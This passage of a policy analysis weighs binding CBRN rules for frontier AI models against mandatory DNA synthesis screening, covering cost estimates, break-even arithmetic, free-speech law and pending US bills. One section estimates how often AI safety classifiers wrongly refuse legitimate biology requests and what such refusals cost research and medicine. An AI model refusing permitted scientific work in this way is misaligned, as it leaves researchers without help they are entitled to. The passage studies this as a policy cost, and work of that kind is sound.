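Most new versions would not need a full review. An office could clear a model quickly if its scores on the government's test were no worse than those of a version it had already approved with the same safeguards. It could also treat models differently according to whether a mistake would be reversible. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, it would be enough to let the office veto the release within a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the developer could go ahead. The law could require explicit approval, however long that took, before a developer published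 the weights of a model near a CBRN threshold.

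## What binding rules would cost, and whether to regulate materials instead

The fifth premise is that rules limited to CBRN risks would prevent more harm than they cause. Some critics think the rules would do more harm than supporters admit, especially to medicine, small companies and American competitiveness. Others would rather control the materials a weapon needs, above all made-to-order DNA.

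### What the published estimates count

The best-known cost estimates come from Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% figure to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. The draft Act had no duties for general-purpose models that year, so the figure is of little use for estimating what a frontier developer would pay to test for CBRN capabilities.

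The closest American estimate comes from the Commerce Department, which proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers under Biden's executive order. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across an industry of no more than 15 companies. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.* calculates that this is 333 hours per company, assuming 15 companies. At about $100 an hour, the wage California's economists assumed for lawyers when they estimated the cost of a privacy rule, the industry total is roughly $500,000 a year.

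The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that an estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even at the higher figure, the total for 15 companies is only about $12 million a year. But these estimates cover only reporting, and leave out the laboratory trials, red teams, classifiers, secure buildings and delayed launches that would make up most of the cost of the duties proposed for CBRN risks.

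Official estimates of paperwork are also unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The same cost analysis asked three chatbots to answer as compliance officers, and for one Californian rule two gave figures about ten times the official one. The analysis calls all such estimates "heroic", and the chatbots' answers are weak evidence.

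A law's total cost probably depends more on how many companies it covers than on the cost to each. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* looks at a proposal on automated decisions so broad that a state agency feared it would cover Excel workbooks. The paper puts the cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, again using language models, and at billions of dollars or more across the economy. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that SB 53 covers only five to eight companies. If eight companies each spent $10 million a year on precautions, the direct cost would be $80 million a year.

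### A break-even example

Suppose, for illustration, that CBRN rules cost $500 million a year, of which $80 million is for the developers' precautions and $420 million is for indirect costs such as delayed products and lost research. The rules pay for themselves if they cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe by at least their yearly cost divided by the cost of the catastrophe.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Cut in yearly probability needed |
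|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 5 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 points |
| $12 trillion | 0.004 points |

The first row is the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. No rule could cut the probability of such an event by 50 percentage points, because nobody thinks the probability is that high. The economic case therefore rests on much larger disasters. A trillion dollars is equivalent to about 100,000 deaths if each is valued at $10 million, somewhat less than the figure US agencies usually use.

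Forecasts put the possible reduction well above 0.05 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening. Cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1.1 points is worth $11 billion a year.

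GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement. In its scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a dangerous pathogen and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply that a single epidemic would cost about $12 trillion. Rules costing $500 million would be worthwhile if they removed at least 0.5% of the added risk.

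There are good reasons to distrust these probabilities. Nobody has seen an epidemic of this kind, so no record exists to check them against. The experts were also wrong about something measurable, as the median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but a follow-up study found that they already had. The Active Site trial also left open whether mid-2025 models helped novices at all. If they did not, the rise to 1.5% may be much too large.

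The forecast reduction also depends on more than any current bill would deliver. The package in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* includes closed weights for all frontier models, protection against attempts to bypass safeguards, and DNA screening in the major economies. An American law that allowed open release or did not cover foreign models would reduce the risk by less than the forecast.

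Several developers already take many of these precautions, so a law would add little to their costs. Most of its benefit would come from binding the least careful developer. If the law reaches that developer, the balance of costs and benefits is more favourable to binding rules than it first appears.

The calculation also treats a certain loss of $500 million as equal to a 0.05% chance of losing $1 trillion. Most people who insure their houses would think it worth paying more than $500 million to avoid that risk. But the calculation can easily leave out costs of binding rules that never appear in a company's accounts, and the largest of these may be in medicine.

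### Refusals that hinder biology and medicine

Anthropic's newest published classifiers flag about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but most of the mistaken flags would affect biologists. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the flags fell on them, the classifiers would block one biology request in 20. They would block virologists more often than ecologists. If 100,000 researchers each lost an hour a month to these blocks, at $100 an hour, the yearly loss would be $120 million, about a quarter of the $500 million in the example.

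Refusals could cost far more by delaying discoveries than by wasting researchers' time. If they caused a one-year delay in a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, the loss would be $10 billion at $10 million per life. One such delay every year would cancel nearly all the benefit that the experts' forecast implies. How likely such delays are is hard to know, because a scientist who gets no answer from a model may soon find it in a journal or may quietly drop the idea.

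Identity checks could spare known laboratories many of these refusals, although small institutions and scientists in poorer countries may struggle to qualify. Lawmakers could also require developers to measure how often they refuse legitimate biologists and to answer appeals within a few days.

### Small developers

A fixed cost is a larger share of a small company's revenue. Wan's upper figure of $815,500 is 1.6% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 million, and 0.004% for one with $20 billion.

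The laws passed so far mostly avoid placing these costs on small developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) concludes that neither California's law nor New York's, as the legislature first passed it, was written to apply to them. New York's original text also exempted accredited universities doing academic research. These exemptions address the objection about cost but leave the same safety gap as other size-based thresholds.

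Free testing would remove much of the burden on small developers. In *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology* (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, asked Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $8 million a year to develop safety standards for AI in biology. If CAISI also tested models for free, a small developer would pay for safeguards only if the tests found a risk.

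Some critics would regulate harmful uses of AI rather than developers. This would add little to existing law on CBRN weapons, which already makes building one a crime. As a general approach, it could also cost small businesses more. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on rules about use could burden firms throughout the economy, most of which have never trained a model.

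### Ground lost to China

CSIS acknowledges that governments have to weigh protection against economic and technological competition. Concern about competition is reasonable when one estimate puts Chinese developers only seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A 90-day review before every release would equal about 40% of that lead, and a 30-day review about 13%.

But delaying a release does not delay research by the same amount, because while officials examine the finished model, its developer can use it internally and train the next one. The company loses some sales, and customers wait for a better product. An order that stopped internal use would slow research much more, which is a reason to reserve such orders for emergencies.

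China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, though the rules are largely about political content. Chinese models kept improving quickly under these rules. Progress might have been faster without them, but this counts against the claim that any check before release makes a country fall behind its competitors.

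*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, argues that competition holds down the price of AI, so most of its economic value may go to the people who use it. If so, a modest cost to developers would do little damage to growth in the wider economy, as long as it does not keep good models from users.

Security requirements help the United States compete because they make it harder for rivals to steal model weights. The objection that binding rules hurt American competitiveness is therefore strongest against slow approvals and weakest against rules on theft. Foreign open-weight models are a separate problem because they limit how much an American rule can improve safety, regardless of its cost.

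### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the publication of information, including much dangerous information. Federal appeals courts have recognised computer code as a form of speech for more than 20 years. But in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did. The government could defend a limit on publishing model weights in the same way.

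A CBRN rule is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a general one because it singles out a subject. Courts usually uphold such a rule only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass death is clearly a compelling interest, so the outcome would probably depend on whether the rule restricts too much speech. A ban limited to models that failed a worst-case test would be much more likely to survive than a licence requirement for every open model.

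The nearest precedent is a 1979 case in which a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The outcome also shows that a court order can do little once the information is available elsewhere.

Disclosure requirements face a different challenge, because the Constitution also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer might cite that decision to challenge a requirement to publish a safety framework. The government could answer that test results for weapons risks are facts about a product, more like a crash rating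 than an opinion on a political controversy.

Courts have barely begun to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech. Requirements to test a model and guard its weights raise fewer First Amendment difficulties, since neither stops anyone from saying anything. Congress could write each requirement as a separate provision, so that a court could strike down a limit on open release and leave the others in force.

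### How DNA synthesis screening works

A laboratory can order a gene online by sending the sequence as text to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. DNA sellers could therefore stop some biological attacks, whatever advice the attacker has received.

Screening involves two checks before a DNA synthesis company ships an order. Software compares the requested sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the company investigates any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material, so a vaccine laboratory may receive a sequence that a stranger would be refused. US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer.

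Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made a virus from chemically synthesised genetic material. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, and leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009. But NTI found in 2025 that some companies screened rigorously, some partially and some not at all. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff warned that some suppliers may not check customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders.

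### What is mandatory now

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy that makes parts of this practice a condition of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research will have to use approved suppliers when buying synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA, or benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. The requirements phase in and take full effect in October 2027.

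The national screening policy requires approved suppliers to put every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through a screening service that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified service has not authorised. Under the 2024 framework that the policy replaces, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now test them by posing as an attacker. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

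Private laboratories, companies and individuals that take no federal research money have no such duty. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy protects the public mainly if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Suppliers that sell only to buyers without federal money have little reason to screen, because skipping the checks lets them undercut competitors that pay for them. The same incentive leads careless AI developers to skip safeguards.

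*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other criticisms from scientists interviewed by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought that determined buyers might still avoid its checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover machines already in use and that ordering DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. A future president could also revise or withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule.

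### The June 2026 letter and the bills

In early June 2026, leaders of AI and biotechnology companies asked Congress to require all suppliers of DNA or synthesis machines to screen orders and customers. They also wanted suppliers to record orders so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and the DNA maker Twist Bioscience. They asked Congress to act that session and suggested that states consider their own rules.

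*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls the evidence about present threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and bases the case for screening on decades of concern about biosecurity. This helped attract people who disagree about AI, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Josh Wentzel, one of the organisers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the request was "noncontroversial".

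AI companies lose little by asking for rules on other companies' products. But Twist and other DNA makers, which would have to comply, also signed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic also called for binding rules on AI models that month, so the letter is poor evidence that they see DNA screening as a substitute for such rules.

The organisers hoped to advance the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on January 29. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write screening rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Auditors would test suppliers at random, and a shared system would help suppliers spot suspicious patterns across companies without exposing customers' data. Individual violators would owe up to $500,000,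 and organisations up to $750,000.

S. 3741 also includes measures meant to limit the burden on science. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. A law on AI models could use both ideas. One weakness is that the bill would not cover a US company that sold only abroad, because it defines suppliers by their sales to American buyers. NTI wants the rules to cover foreign customers as well.

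None of this is law yet. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. A House counterpart, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November NTI was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The House passed another bill, H.R. 3029, in July, but the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* describes its standards as voluntary. According to BillTrack50, that bill would authorise $5 million a year for NIST and was sent to a Senate committee on July 21.

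### Models or materials

Rules on models and rules on materials fail in different circumstances.

| | Duties on AI models | Controls on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Limit advice at every stage | Stop attempts that depend on ordering DNA |
| Chemical weapons | Limit specialist advice | Cover the most dangerous substances, but many ingredients have everyday uses |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Little evidence of benefit | Already the main protection |
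| Evasion | The attacker uses a model without safeguards | The attacker finds a careless supplier or another source |
| Main costs | Tests, security and refused research | Checks by suppliers and delays for laboratories |
| Coverage | Developers that the law can reach | Suppliers that the law can reach, whichever model the attacker used |

For radiological and nuclear weapons, the proposal to regulate materials instead is largely right, because the main obstacle is getting the material. Money spent on security at a hospital with a strong radioactive source would probably do more good than money spent on another chatbot test.

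Chemical weapons are harder to prevent by regulating materials alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts listed substances, but industry uses many unlisted ones in bulk, and checking every buyer would be expensive. Controls on materials also depend on political attention as much as controls on models do. The main US programme for securing dangerous chemicals at industrial sites lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it.

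The choice between regulating models and regulating materials mainly concerns biology. Gene synthesis screening has a great advantage there because it works even if the attacker uses a foreign open-weight model with its safeguards removed. It is also well tested. Its costs seem bearable, since Quartz (2026) reports that many of the largest suppliers already screen even though no law requires it. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* supports screening, although AEI has also published warnings about the cost of broad AI laws.

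But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not check. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Meeting that goal could still leave almost a fifth of suppliers not doing both, so they also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers those are. An American law would have some influence abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep selling to the United States, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

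AI may also weaken screening, because biological design tools can create sequences unlike any on an official list. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screening services against AI-designed sequences. Rules on the most capable design tools would then help protect the screening system.

The better screening becomes, the less risk remains for rules on models to reduce. In the experts' forecast, both measures together cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. Suppose screening alone would cut it to 0.8%. Rules on models would then account for the last 0.4 points, worth $4 billion a year if the catastrophe costs $1 trillion. If the rules cost $500 million, they would stop being worthwhile only if screening alone brought the risk below 0.45%, which is about 95% of the reduction from both measures. If the rules also delayed one treatment a year like the one described above, their cost would rise to $10.5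 billion, more than double their $4 billion benefit.

Rules on models and controls on materials therefore complement each other against biological weapons, provided that the rules on models do not seriously obstruct medicine. The Belfer Center recommends both licensed auditors to enforce safeguards on frontier models and universal screening that includes private buyers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats both measures as parts of prevention, alongside work on detection, response and recovery. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

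If Congress had time in 2027 for either binding rules for models or universal DNA screening, but not both, screening would be the better choice for biology. The bills are already written, the industry supports them, and Congress would not first have to settle how much today's models help a novice. The bills would not address chemical weapons, or an attacker who does not need to order DNA.
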